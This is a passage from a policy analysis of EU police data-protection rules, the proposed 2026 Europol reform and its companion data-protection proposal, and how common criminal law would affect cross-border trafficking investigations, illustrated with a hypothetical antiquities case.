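The study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, which EDRi published in May 2026, looks more closely at Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia. EDRi commissioned researchers in each country to answer the same questions. They mainly analysed laws, court decisions and official reports, along with press coverage and material from civil-society groups.

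It found that all five countries restrict people's rights too broadly or add grounds that the LED does not contain. Greece allows restrictions that "enable" authorities to perform their duties, which could cover almost anything police do. Bulgaria adds "public order" without defining it, and its law omits the requirement that a restriction be necessary and proportionate. Hamburg exempts data that come from or go to intelligence services.

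The strongest evidence about practice comes from France, where the supervisory authority, the CNIL, found severe violations in the national criminal-records database, TAJ, in October 2024. Many people did not know they were in it, and there was a large backlog of requests for access, correction and deletion. The CNIL gave the controller until 31 October 2026 to comply. If the dealer's false record were in such a database, police could keep using it while a request to correct or delete it waited.

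EDRi campaigns against the expansion of police surveillance, and it chose the countries and the questions. It says the summary report represents its own views, not those of the researchers. These are reasons to check its conclusions. However, anyone can compare the laws it quotes with the LED, and the CNIL's findings do not depend on EDRi's opinion.

The lack of data is a more serious limit. Only France publishes yearly figures on indirect requests, and none of the five countries has statistics on requests made directly to police. The study can therefore show that police have wide powers to refuse access, but not how often they misuse them. The research, mostly from 2023 and 2024, also doesn't cover any Nordic or Baltic country and uses Hamburg to represent German police law.

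The Council of the EU gives a more favourable account, saying that authorities have sound procedures and properly justify their refusals. That account relies on the governments whose police handle the requests, and it includes no refusal rates either.

### How much secrecy an investigation needs

Police have a strong case for secrecy during an investigation. If the dealer were a smuggler, he or she could easily find out whether police were watching by making an access request. A positive answer could give the dealer time to move the figurines and warn buyers. In a human-trafficking case, a trafficker might force a victim to request her own file to learn what she had told police.

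If police refused requests only from people under investigation, a refusal would reveal the investigation. Police may therefore need to give the same neutral answer to everyone who asks about certain files, including people who are not in them.

Article 15 allows restrictions to protect investigations, public or national security, and other people's rights, but only to the extent necessary and for as long as necessary. Applied to the dealer, this supports some restrictions much better than others:

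| Restriction | Does the need for secrecy justify it? |
|---|---|
| Refusing access during a live investigation | Yes, if an answer could harm the investigation |
| Giving everyone a neutral answer about covert operations | Often, because different answers could reveal who is a target |
| Refusing all access to a general police database | Rarely, because it also contains closed cases, victims and witnesses |
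| Refusing access after the case has ended | Only if a reason remains, such as protecting an informant |
| Withholding the file from the supervisory authority or the reviewing court | No, because they can examine it confidentially |
| Leaving a known error in the file | No |

The LED is not entirely clear about how restrictions on access apply to general databases. Its preamble requires police to examine each request individually, while Article 15(2) lets countries define categories of data to which restrictions may apply. The two can be reconciled if police use the categories to identify where a restriction may be needed, and an officer still checks whether it is needed for the person asking.

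Police also complain about the workload, since people don't have to say which data they want and a request covering many years can take a long time to answer. Police could reasonably ask the dealer which events prompted the request and search those records first. But they can't make such details a condition of access, because the dealer may not know that the problem began with a database in country A.

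Police should correct a false link without delay, even when they must keep the correction secret. Country A can separate the dealer from the smuggler in its records and notify countries B and D without telling the dealer. Once disclosure would no longer harm the investigation, the dealer can ask again and use the answer to claim compensation for lost business. Police should therefore keep a restricted record of the error and of everyone who received the false link, even after they remove it from their working files.

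## What would the reforms proposed in June 2026 change?

The reforms would let national police share data with Europol automatically and analyse it together on Europol's systems. They would also give Europol more freedom to use data about people with no known link to crime. The European Parliament and the Council must both approve the reforms before they become law.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 24 June, would replace the entire Europol Regulation. A companion proposal would amend the EUDPR, the data-protection law for EU institutions and agencies. Europol would still have no power to arrest people or search their homes.

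### The case for a new law

According to the European Commission, countries hold criminal information in separate systems and differ in how much they send to Europol. Europol may therefore receive a file on the dealer in country B but nothing about the seller in country A. An evaluation covering 2017 to 2024 found that Europol had significantly strengthened the exchange of information, but that its support did not always fit well into national investigations.

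The Commission also argues that complex data-protection procedures discourage investigators from using Europol's newer tools. It cites a 2025 statement by European police chiefs on the benefits of a stronger, more operational Europol. Police chiefs know where cooperation fails, but they would also benefit from the new powers, so their support is better evidence that the problems exist than that every proposed power is necessary.

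### Automatic links to national case files

Countries must already send Europol relevant information, but when police exchange messages through SIENA, an officer decides in each case whether Europol needs a copy. The proposal would connect Europol's tools to national case-management systems, so software could share information without an officer sending it by hand. A yearly assessment would examine what each country contributes.

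Europol would also run a cross-matching service where police could upload data and search for links. If the art-crime unit in country A uploaded the name of the seller's firm, the service might show that police in country B had come across the same firm while investigating the dealer. The unit would then know which country to ask for the file.

Under Article 33, whoever supplied the data would still decide what Europol may use them for and who may see them. Country D could, for example, let Europol use its file on the director only to check for matches, but someone would have to set that restriction before the software shared the file. An officer who sends a file by hand may notice that the director is a burglary victim, while an automatic link depends on the database labelling the director correctly.

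The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU's financial interests, would be able to check for matches in Europol's data on those crimes regardless of restrictions set by national police or EU agencies. This might matter if traffickers also evaded customs duties. The Commission justifies this exception by citing the obligations that countries and EU bodies already have towards the EPPO.

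In EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), the Protect Not Surveil coalition objects to the "automatic and systematic upload" of police information. The Commission describes the change in similar terms, as automated sharing that ends manual handling. The coalition also predicts that Europol will unlawfully access more people's data. That is less certain, because receiving more data is not in itself unlawful. However, a mistake in a national file would reach Europol faster, and an officer would be less likely to catch it.

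### The Police Shared Data Space

The Police Shared Data Space would be a digital workspace where police from several countries could start a joint analysis and carry it out with Europol. Since 2022, countries have been able to let Europol share selected information with other countries for joint analysis in a specific investigation. The proposal would create a permanent system for this work. The system would also give national police direct access to tools that Europol develops, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *New Europol Regulation*.

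In the example investigation, countries A, B, C and D could each add their records on the figurines to one workspace. A network tool could then find the chain from the dealer to the director in a single search, without three rounds of requests.

The proposal's safeguards would leave police in control of the data they supply, set rules for access, storage periods and logging, and keep different kinds of processing separate. Officers would log in with an "EU Police Digital Identity", which would have to meet minimum requirements for access.

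These safeguards would help show who opened a record, but not whether police had good reason to combine it with others. The proposal leaves in place the national laws that implement the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), so police sharing the workspace would still follow different rules about what they may add to it. A German force, for example, would still need a German legal basis to add its files and use the results, and could not add data that its state's law excludes from analysis.

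### Rules for Europol's own systems

The present regulation focuses more on what Europol may do with data than on the computer systems it uses. The proposed regulation would describe the main systems individually, including an analytical environment, where Europol would store and analyse data for its own tasks, and a cloud infrastructure to support storage, analysis and exchange.

The European Commission presents these rules as a central safeguard, while EDRi says they would legalise several unregulated IT systems. Both could be right, because a clear legal basis would make it easier for Europol to keep using a system and would also give inspectors a standard to check it against. But new rules would not by themselves fix existing systems. In February 2026, Europol had still not made all the security improvements the EDPS had recommended for its Computer Forensic Network. Lawmakers could require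 Europol to complete that work before it connects national systems to its own.

### People with no known role in a crime

Article 32 contains the change that would have the widest effect on ordinary people. Under current rules, Europol must generally categorise people, for example as suspects or witnesses, before using their data, with an exception for specific investigations that need uncategorised data.

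Under the proposal, Europol would have to distinguish between categories only "where applicable and as far as possible". It could process data on people outside every category whenever this was necessary and proportionate for its tasks. Three safeguards would apply to these data:

- Europol would delete them immediately once they had served their purpose.
- It would inform its data protection officer.
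- It would keep them functionally separate from categorised data.

In an invented example, police seize phones from a human-trafficking ring, and the phones hold data on 3,000 people. After a year's work, Europol has identified 60 of them as suspects, contacts, victims or witnesses. The other 2,940 are mostly relatives, friends and tradespeople.

If Europol received the phones for sorting under the present rules, it could not keep data on people who still fitted no category when the time limit ran out. Under the proposal, it could keep analysing data on the 2,940 people for as long as this served a legitimate purpose.

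The Commission argues that a person's relevance may emerge only later. A driver who looks like an ordinary contact might turn out to have moved victims between flats. The Commission is right, but the same could be true of anyone on the phones, so its argument doesn't help Europol decide when to delete their data, whereas a fixed review date would.

The Commission also says the change would align Europol with the EUDPR and with the rules for national police, who must distinguish between people only as far as possible. One argument for holding Europol to stricter rules than the police forces it supports is that it combines data from many countries, so someone who appears in its files by accident may come to the attention of far more investigators.

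The evidence for the change is mixed. The Commission calls the current categories a "key operational bottleneck". But Europol has so far met every deadline for categorising people, and it barely used its power to analyse uncategorised data in 2024. Investigators may be avoiding that power because it is too cumbersome, but lawmakers could simplify the procedure without removing the link to a specific investigation.

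Under the proposal, Europol could use data about many more people, even if, as the Commission says, there are no new categories of personal data and no new purposes. The Commission itself calls the new approach "a fundamental shift".

EDRi objects that oversight of these cases would pass from the EDPS to Europol's data protection officer, who it says lacks independence and power. This overstates the shift in oversight, because the EDPS would remain Europol's supervisor and could still inspect it and order it to delete data. EU law also protects the independence of data protection officers, and Europol's own officer raised the alarm about the Computer Forensic Network in 2019. But the officer, unlike the EDPS, cannot ban processing, so telling only the officer is a weaker check.

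The coalition also says that the proposal would lower the threshold for using biometric data. Article 76 of the EUDPR allows its use only where strictly necessary. The companion proposal would leave that article unchanged but let specific rules in Europol's own regulation take precedence. Lawmakers could prevent a lower standard by repeating the words "strictly necessary" in the new Europol Regulation.

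### Searching national databases through Prüm II

Prüm II already provides for Europol to search national police databases with data it has received from non-EU countries. Article 136 of the proposal would amend Prüm II to let Europol use the system. If the final text covers data from EU countries too, Europol could search for the fingerprint from the packing crate, so country A would not have to.

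Europol's searches would need the same human checks as searches by national police, especially if a network tool rather than an investigator suggested whom to search for.

### Data from companies

Companies can send personal data to Europol and use its infrastructure to exchange data with national police. The country involved currently decides whether Europol may see such an exchange. Under the proposal, Europol would receive a copy whenever the exchange concerned a crime within its remit, which includes all five kinds of trafficking.

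Suppose a marketplace used this channel to send country A the seller's payment details. Europol could compare them with data from other cases and notice that the same account had received money for ivory. If country A used the channel, it could no longer keep the details from Europol, but police and companies could still use another channel.

Europol would have to pass relevant information it receives from companies to the countries concerned. It could send personal data to companies only where necessary and proportionate, with special conditions for many companies outside the EU. It would also report on these dealings to its Management Board, the EU institutions and national parliaments.

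### Joint analysis with non-EU countries

Europol can already exchange personal data with some non-EU countries. The proposal would also let it process criminal intelligence jointly with partner countries and send experts there to coordinate operations. Countries associated with the Schengen area, such as Norway and Switzerland, could get direct access to some of Europol's exchange systems through international agreements.

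The European Commission's companion *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on data protection would set common transfer rules for Europol and other EU agencies. These rules largely follow the LED's rules for national police, so an agency could decide for itself that a country's safeguards were appropriate if it documented each transfer made on this basis and told the EDPS which categories of transfers it made.

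If Europol wanted to analyse the figurine network with country E, where looters may have found the figurines, it would need country D's authorisation to share the information country D had supplied. Country D could also give a general authorisation for such transfers, and then Europol would not have to ask about the director individually. A general authorisation saves time but is risky for joint analysis, because country D cannot know in advance which links the software will draw from its file. Country D could limit the authorisation to particular countries and crimes, and exclude data about victims.

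### AI development

Europol can already use data from real investigations in research projects, under the safeguards in Article 33a of the current regulation. Under the proposal, it could also develop, host and run shared AI tools for national police. Several countries could jointly ask it to build a particular tool. Europol could also test AI in regulatory sandboxes and help police move AI tools from research into daily use.

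A shared tool could help smaller forces, such as an art-crime unit with five officers that cannot train and test its own model for linking auction records in several languages. One well-documented tool would also be easier to inspect than 27 different ones. But if it often mistook people with common Greek surnames for one another, police across the EU would make the same mistake. Europol would normally be the tool's provider under the AI Act. If the tool ranked suspects, Europol would have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems once they apply.

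Article 102 would again require prior authorisation, an isolated environment and restricted access for research projects. Certain projects would also need a data-protection impact assessment. These requirements would not apply to developing or deploying existing tools if the nature, scope and purpose of the processing stayed the same.

That exception makes sense for a security update, but is harder to apply to a model retrained on new data. If Europol retrained its auction-record model on escort adverts to find trafficking victims, the purpose and scope would clearly change, so the safeguards should apply. If it retrained the model on another million auction records, it could argue that neither had changed, even though the new version might link different people. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a new accuracy and bias test whenever retraining might change the results for individuals.

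### Starting before the EDPS has been consulted

Europol must normally consult the EDPS before starting a new type of processing that poses a high risk to people's rights. The EDPS's *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's environment* (2026) concerns one such consultation, on a system for retrieving and processing online data. In urgent cases, Europol can already begin processing before the consultation ends, but only once it has started.

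In justified cases of urgent operational necessity, Article 108 would let Europol begin certain processing and consult the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) afterwards. Europol would still have to notify the EDPS beforehand and involve its own data protection officer. European Digital Rights (EDRi) says Europol could also go ahead if the EDPS gave no opinion within two months.

The coalition calls the current check "prior approval", which is too strong because a consultation normally ends in advice. The timing still matters, because if a new tool wrongly links a victim to a trafficker in its first week, a review the following month will come too late to stop police from acting on the link. An urgent start is easiest to justify for a tool that searches for a missing person in one case. Lawmakers could limit urgent starts to such cases and require Europol to stop using the tool unless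 it submits the full consultation within a few days.

### Options, costs and the scrutiny board's criticism

The impact assessment compared two approaches. One would improve the present model through links to national case systems and more regular checks against Europol's data. The other would change the model by adding the Police Shared Data Space, placing Europol support offices in EU countries and rewriting the data-processing rules. The European Commission chose a combination of the two, with these estimated costs:

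| Cost | EU countries together | Europol |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | €255 million | €240 million |
| Each year | €48 million | €78 million |
| Total, 2028–2034 | €590 million | €789 million |

The Commission expects shared systems to save about €42 million compared with separate ones. It puts the total additional EU funding at about €1.053 billion, more than the €789 million in the table, possibly because the impact assessment left out technology development. EDRi says the reform allocates €3 billion to Europol but does not explain the figure. The €3 billion may include money that Europol would receive without the reform.

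The assessment's omission of technology development is a weakness. The Commission explains that it concentrated on the most sensitive issues and left out areas that already had broad support. But support for AI tools does not show how they would affect people they wrongly link to a crime.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's independent reviewer of impact assessments, examined a draft in April. The Commission reports that the board's opinion was positive. In full, the verdict of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) was "positive with reservations", because the draft still had "significant shortcomings". The board asked for seven improvements:

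- a much better assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and cybersecurity, showing how the safeguards would work in practice
- an explanation of why Europol needs another reform so soon after the one in 2022
- evidence of how large the problems are, including observational data
- specific and measurable objectives, with clearer links between the problems and the options
- a better description of some measures, such as the police cloud and cooperation with Eurojust
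- a consistent calculation of costs
- measurable targets for judging whether the reform works

The Commission says it then revised the assessment, adding operational data and examining the effects and safeguards in more depth. The board's criticism therefore applies to the earlier draft, but its request for evidence is still a good test of the final proposal, especially the new rules on categories. To meet that request, the Commission would need to show how many investigations the present rules delayed, for how long, and whether a smaller change would have helped.

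### The companion proposal on data protection

The EU's justice and home-affairs agencies follow partly different data-protection rules. The EPPO has its own, and the EUDPR leaves some questions open for the others. The companion proposal would create common rules but allow special rules to remain in the laws that govern Europol, Eurojust and the EPPO.

| Subject | Present rule for Europol | Proposed rule |
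|---|---|---|
| Data breaches | Notify the EDPS within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Notify within 96 hours, and only if a high risk is likely |
| Requests to see one's data | Europol may refuse if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive | Europol may also refuse if someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data |
| Logs | Europol must log access and changes | Nobody may modify the logs, and national authorities can obtain them for data-protection investigations |
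| Automated decisions | Prohibited unless EU law authorises them with safeguards | Allowed only if EU law authorises them with safeguards |
| Fines | The EDPS can fine Europol for disobeying certain orders | The same power would apply to all the agencies |

The rule on automated decisions would change more in wording than in substance. People would keep at least the right to have a human intervene.

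The rule on logs is a clear improvement. If the director in the example had become a suspect because someone altered a record at Europol, a protected log could help show who did it. Country A's authorities could ask for the log if they were investigating a breach of data-protection rules.

The new limit on access requests is more worrying. Suppose police have confused a dealer with a smuggler, and the dealer asks Europol for their personal data to claim compensation for lost business. Europol might refuse, arguing that the dealer wants money rather than data protection. It would have to justify the refusal, and the dealer could reply that compensation for unlawful processing is itself a data-protection right. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by stating that a request made to correct an error, defend against a criminal charge or seek compensation is never abusive.

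Raising the threshold for reporting breaches would reduce paperwork, but could hide patterns. An officer opening one wrong file may not create a high risk, but fifty such incidents could show that the system gives too many people access. The EDPS might not hear of them until it inspected Europol.

The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for this proposal, calling the amendments limited and largely technical. That description fits the log rules better than the limit on access requests.

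### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS issued a separate opinion on each of the two proposals, and its opinion on the companion proposal (Opinion 17/2026) is the more favourable. According to *A coherent data protection framework for EU Justice and Home Affairs agencies* (2026), a notice by Malta's supervisory authority, the IDPC, the EDPS has long called for a consistent framework and welcomes the proposal's aim. The EDPS still wants improvements, because common rules will achieve little without effective supervision and enforcement.

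The companion proposal would give the EDPS the same powers over all the agencies, but Europol has been subject to most of those powers since 2022. The EDPS could refer matters to the EU Court of Justice only under the conditions in the EU treaties, so the proposal would probably not change the outcome of the November 2026 judgment, in which the court held that the EDPS could not challenge the 2022 Europol amendment.

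Opinion 18/2026, on the Europol proposal, is more critical. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reports that the EDPS supports a stronger Europol but sees "serious risks" in letting it process data about people with no established link to a criminal investigation, for an extended and unspecified period. The EDPS makes these recommendations:

- **Stricter limits on purposes and storage.** The duty to delete uncategorised data once they have served their purpose sets no date. Lawmakers could keep the present 18-month limit for categorising people.
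- **Clear criteria for when processing is necessary.** Europol's tasks are broad, so "necessary for its tasks" may exclude very little. A link to a specific investigation, as in the present rules, would be easier to check.
- **Clearer rules on access to the systems and on their supervision.** This matters most for the Police Shared Data Space, where Europol and several national forces could all use the same data. A person with a complaint would need to know which of them was responsible, and the EDPS and national authorities would need to know who should investigate.

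### Where the proposals stand

Parliament and the Council decide on both proposals as equals, and either can ask for amendments. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records that the Council's secretariat sent Opinion 17/2026 to national delegations on 20 August. The companion proposal was still at first reading on 13 November, according to BILL's *Protection of individuals with regard to the processing of operational personal data*, an AI-generated legislative tracker.

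The Commission's funding figures for 2028 onwards are only indicative because they depend on negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget. Even after the reforms were adopted, Europol would introduce its main new systems in phases, so police could not use all of them immediately. The Council appointed Jürgen Ebner as Europol's new executive director on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Europol* (2026).

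## What would more uniform law change for a trafficking investigation?

Common definitions and penalties would make it harder for one EU country to refuse another's request for help. Common data-protection rules would settle some doubts about what police may do and give people more equal rights, but would not by themselves let police collect anything new. Common powers to collect and share data would change investigations the most, and would also bring the most people's data into police analysis. None of these laws would provide the staff, expertise and reliable records that many investigations lack.

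### What the EU can make uniform

The EU's treaties let it set minimum rules for defining and punishing a list of serious cross-border crimes, including trafficking in people, drugs and arms. The EU may also define offences when this is essential for enforcing a policy it has already harmonised, as it did for wildlife crime. Trafficking in cultural goods is not on the list. National governments could add it, but only unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent. Otherwise, lawmakers might argue that a common offence is essential for enforcing the EU's import rules.

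The treaties allow data-protection law to take the form of a regulation or a directive. Lawmakers chose a directive for police because criminal justice is sensitive and national systems are complex, according to the European Commission's *First report on application and functioning of the Data Protection Law Enforcement* (2022). Even under a regulation, police would need a law authorising each task, unless the regulation itself authorised it.

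The EU can also legislate on how police collect, store, analyse and exchange information, as it did for automated searches in Prüm II. A common law on scraping or network analysis would affect everyday police work more than Prüm II does, and the treaties leave each country responsible for its own internal security.

### Which trafficking offences the EU has defined

| Trafficking in | EU rules on the offence | Lowest maximum prison sentence a country may set |
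|---|---|---|
| People | Directive 2011/36/EU, as amended by Directive (EU) 2024/1712 | 5 years, or 10 in aggravated cases |
| Wildlife | Environmental Crime Directive, (EU) 2024/1203 | 3 years for illegal trade in protected species |
| Drugs | Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA | Between 1 and 3 years, with higher levels for large quantities, the most harmful drugs and organised groups |
| Firearms | Proposal of February 2026, not yet law | 8 years for trafficking and illicit manufacture |
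| Cultural goods | No general EU offence | None |

A judge can impose a shorter sentence than these, and a country can set a higher maximum. Denmark takes no part in the directives on people and wildlife.

Human trafficking has the most detailed definition. Prosecutors must prove an act (such as recruiting or housing someone), a means (such as force or deception) and the purpose of exploitation. If the victim is a child, they don't have to prove the means. The 2024 amendment, which countries had to put into national law by 15 July 2026, also requires countries to punish people who knowingly use a trafficking victim's services. In network analysis, a customer whose number is in a trafficker's phone may now be a suspect rather than just a contact, if he knew the woman was a victim.

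The Environmental Crime Directive covers trade in species that EU wildlife-trade law protects, unless the quantity is negligible. Investigators in two countries can therefore check an advert against the same list of species. Countries had until 21 May 2026 to put the directive into national law.

The drugs rules, which date from 2004, cover production, sale, transport and import, but not acts solely for personal use. Penalties for small-scale dealing can differ widely because a country may set a maximum sentence as low as one year for a basic offence.

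The EU has no rules on firearms offences yet, according to the European Parliament's summary of a proposal made in February. Existing EU rules cover only legal ownership and transfer, and countries define and punish firearms offences very differently (European Commission, 2026). The proposal would define crimes ranging from trafficking to the illicit use of blueprints for 3D-printed guns. It would also create a minimum dataset on seized firearms (eucrim), which could help a linking tool because records from different countries would contain the same fields. The proposal's title shows that it would also amend the EU's 2024 directive on recovering and confiscating criminal assets.

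The EU has only partial rules on cultural goods. Its import regulation bans bringing cultural goods into the EU if their removal from the country where they were made or found broke that country's law, but each EU country sets its own penalties. The regulation does not cover objects that looters dig up inside the EU.

The Council of Europe's Nicosia Convention, in force since 2022, binds only the countries that have ratified it. They must act against theft, unlawful excavation, illegal import and export, and the knowing purchase or sale of stolen or looted objects. They may choose non-criminal penalties for some of this conduct, including unlawful excavation, and the convention sets no minimum prison sentence. Two countries could therefore both comply with it and still punish the same sale very differently.

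### How penalties open and close cross-border tools

Many cross-border tools depend on the maximum sentence for the offence. Suppose that selling antiquities without proof of lawful origin carries a maximum of two years in prison in country A but only an administrative fine in country D.

| Tool | Penalty condition | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Police request for information | More than one year in the country that answers | Country D may refuse |
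| European Investigation Order (EIO) for a search | Three years in the requesting country, for offences on the EU's list | Country D may refuse because the sale is not a crime there |
| e-Evidence order for messages | Normally three years in the requesting country | Not available |
| European arrest warrant, a request to arrest and hand over a person | One year in the requesting country, or three to prevent a comparison of the two countries' laws | Available, but country D may refuse |

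Theft and handling stolen goods are crimes throughout the EU, so the difference matters less if police can prove that the figurines came from a museum. It matters more for objects that looters dug up, because there may be no theft report or photograph.

Country A could remove several of these barriers without any new EU law. The lists for EIOs and arrest warrants both include trafficking in cultural goods but leave its definition to the requesting country's law. If country A raised its maximum sentence to three years, country D could no longer refuse a search merely because the sale was not a crime there. Country D could still refuse a measure that its law reserves for other offences, such as a telephone tap.

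A money-laundering charge can sometimes have the same effect. A 2018 directive requires countries to set a maximum prison sentence of at least four years for intentional laundering, so a prosecutor with evidence that the seller hid criminal profits could order disclosure of the seller's messages in the laundering case. But the prosecutor would need grounds to suspect laundering, and a missing export licence does not show that anyone concealed money.

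### How national data-protection laws still differ

The LED has given police common principles since 2018, but two-thirds of EU countries missed the deadline for putting it into national law. The European Commission took action against 19 of them, and in 2021 the EU Court of Justice ordered Spain to pay a lump sum and a continuing penalty.

By 2022 the Commission considered the national laws satisfactory overall, but found several gaps that matter for AI tools. Storage rules varied widely, and some countries let police set their own time limits, so police in one country might have to delete a record that police in another could keep for years. Some countries allowed automated decisions without guaranteeing that a person could intervene. A few had added grounds for processing sensitive data, such as averting a danger to someone's property.

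Some problems remain. In the EDPB's January 2026 survey, 19 supervisory authorities reported no significant new problems with their national laws, but eight did:

- **Poland's** authority reported that the law implements Article 4, on basic principles such as purpose limitation, incorrectly. It does not implement Article 17, on checks by the supervisory authority, at all.
- **The Netherlands** divides criminal data into overlapping categories and more than 15 subcategories, each with broadly defined purposes.
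- **Czechia** has not adequately implemented the strict rules for sensitive data in Article 10, according to its authority.
- **Italy** has allowed general administrative acts to provide a legal basis for processing since December 2021, but has not adopted the secondary rules it planned on storage and people's rights.

These are the authorities' opinions, not court rulings, but they show why the same software might need different settings in each country. A Dutch force would have to match each record to the Dutch subcategories. A Polish force might follow Polish law and still breach the LED. EDRi's *Evaluation of EU’s Law Enforcement Directive shows implementation still fragmented and insufficient* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the five countries it examined.

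Differences between criminal laws can also change which data-protection law applies. The LED covers work against criminal offences, while an authority that deals only with administrative offences usually follows the GDPR. To decide whether an offence is criminal, the CJEU considers how national law classifies it, its nature, and how severe the penalty can be. In the example, the inspectors who fine antiquities sellers in country D might work under the GDPR, while police in country A investigate the same kind of sale under the LED. Both would investigate a common criminal offence under the LED, provided country D gave its inspectors that task.

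### What slows trafficking investigations

The best available evidence on delays in cultural-goods cases comes from *Illicit trade in cultural goods in Europe*, a study for the European Commission by Brodie, Yates and colleagues (2019). They carried out 36 interviews, surveyed people who work on the trade, and looked for obstacles throughout the criminal justice system.

| Obstacle | What they found | Would common law remove it? |
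|---|---|---|
| Different laws | Countries disagree about what counts as an antiquity, who owns it and which sales are crimes | Partly |
| Too few staff | 10 of 12 officials said that a lack of resources made illicit trade easier | No |
| Poor records | Some countries had no database or statistics | Partly, if it required common records |
| Reluctance to share | Police and customs in the same country often closed their databases to each other | Partly, if it created a duty to share |

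Differences between national laws can stop an investigation. In one case, an Amsterdam dealer bought an object in good faith that had been stolen from a German museum. German authorities asked the Dutch to question the dealer as a suspect and seize the object, but under Dutch law the dealer was its lawful owner and not a suspect. The museum eventually compensated the dealer. If both countries had defined the criminal offence the same way, that might have settled whether the dealer was a suspect, but not who owned the object, which is a matter of private law.

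Proof was a problem in every country. Police can rarely show that an unrecorded object came from a particular illegal dig, and a common definition of looting would not supply the missing evidence. Lawmakers could make sellers prove that an object was lawful, but in criminal trials such a rule would have to respect the presumption of innocence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Many other delays were unrelated to differences between countries. Officers told Brodie and colleagues that they received tips about suspicious objects but lacked the staff to follow them up. Automated monitoring would not fully solve this, because someone still has to interpret the results. A network tool could add to the backlog by producing more leads than the unit can check.

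Some records were also unsuitable for automatic matching. At the time of the study, INTERPOL's database of stolen art normally required good photographs and detailed descriptions. Churches and small museums often lacked them, and looted archaeological objects usually had none. Common forms would help museums record what they own, but would not help with objects that looters dig up before anyone has recorded them.

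The evidence suggests fewer problems with sharing information across borders than within countries. Police generally said that exchange with foreign police worked well, especially when they could telephone or email a colleague they knew, although official requests took longer. Within their own countries, many police officers did not know whether customs had a relevant database.

Practical measures sometimes coincided with large improvements. In 2014, without needing a new EU law, Latvia began regular training for police, customs, judges, and postal and airport staff. Reported cases of damage to heritage sites fell from 36 that year to three in 2018. The number of Latvian archaeological items visible on eBay from the United States fell from 2,007 in November 2016 to 57 in March 2019. These figures do not prove that the training worked, because sellers may have moved to other sites and fewer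 reports need not mean less looting.

The study is seven years old, and only a dozen officials answered the survey questions quoted here. Its findings may not apply to human trafficking, drugs or firearms, which the interviewees thought received more attention and money. But there are shortages outside art crime too. Only about 20% of operational authorities consider EU-level police training sufficient, and about 170,000 officials still need training, according to The Brussels Times' *Study reveals gaps in EU policing skills, urgent reform proposed* (2026).

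### Is data protection the main obstacle?

Police have some good reasons to complain about data-protection law. *Council Gives Input for Review of Data Protection Directive* (Wahl, 2025) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on the LED at the end of November 2025. The Council found that some authorities considered records of processing, impact assessments and large access requests particularly burdensome. It also described three difficulties that directly affect AI tools.

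National police, like Europol, may have to process large, unsorted datasets, such as the contents of seized phones, before they know which data they need. This fits poorly with purpose limitation. Police must also decide whether the GDPR or the LED applies when they develop software with other bodies or use real case data in development. The Council thinks this uncertainty can discourage innovation. The rules on sending data abroad can also restrict which cloud services police may use.

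EuroCOP, a European organisation of police unions, told the European Commission that effective data protection was essential but that the rules must reflect how officers work in practice. The request is reasonable, but it is not evidence that data protection delays more cases than anything else.

Other evidence points the other way. Brodie and colleagues' chapter on the challenges facing authorities covers awareness, political priority, resources, expertise, legal differences and information sharing, but does not list data protection. The Council found that the LED's common framework had increased trust and made it easier to exchange operational information, especially across borders. This finding is notable because governments, whose police must follow the rules, have good reason to report any problems the rules cause. According to a Commission report, EU lawmakers largely aligned Europol's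 data rules with those for national police in 2022 to help information flow.

The claim therefore seems wrong for ordinary police requests but stronger for AI analysis. An officer who asks country D about one named director usually has a clear purpose. A team that wants to rank every antiquities seller in Europe may have the staff, data and software and still find that the law forbids the search. In that case the law is working as lawmakers and courts intended, so the delay alone is not a reason to change it.

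Some delays come from uncertainty about the law. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' September 2026 research found that authorities have difficulty understanding and complying with the LED. An officer who wrongly believes that the directive forbids an exchange may refuse a lawful request, and a clear example in a guidance note could prevent that without new legislation. The Council has asked for a common method for impact assessments and for guidance on using a single assessment to comply with both the LED and the AI Act.

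None of this evidence shows how many days each obstacle adds to a typical case. The EDPB said the European Commission planned to publish its second report on the LED in May 2026, but in September the Agency for Fundamental Rights still presented its own findings as a contribution to an EU-level assessment. Better figures may come from Directive (EU) 2023/977, which requires countries to report each year how many police requests they refused and on what grounds. If few refusals concern personal data, it will be hard to argue that data protection is the main obstacle to these requests.

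### The figurine investigation under each kind of common law

In the example investigation, suppose again that selling antiquities without proof of lawful origin carries two years in prison in country A and only a fine in country D, and that police cannot yet prove theft.

Three hypothetical EU laws illustrate what could change. The first would make the sale a crime in every country, with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The second would replace the LED with a regulation that applied the same data-protection principles everywhere. The third would let police scrape marketplaces and analyse their files jointly, under the same conditions in each country.

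| Step | Present law | Common offence | Common data-protection rules | Common powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the listings and news report | Depends on country A's police law | Unchanged | Unchanged | Newly lawful if country A lacked this power |
| Look up the firm in country C | Immediate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Join and rank the records | Depends on country A's law | Newly lawful if country A requires a more serious crime | Faster, with one method for assessing risks | Newly lawful in some countries |
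| Ask country D about the director | Country D may refuse | Faster, with an answer normally due in seven days | Slightly faster, with fewer doubts about the rules | Faster, if country D's file is in the joint system |
| Order the seller's messages | Not available | Newly lawful with a judge's order | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Search a warehouse in country D | Country D may refuse | Harder to refuse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
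| Use the graph in court | National law decides | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Correct a false link | Up to four national procedures | Unchanged | Faster, with the same rights everywhere | Possibly slower, because more forces hold the data |

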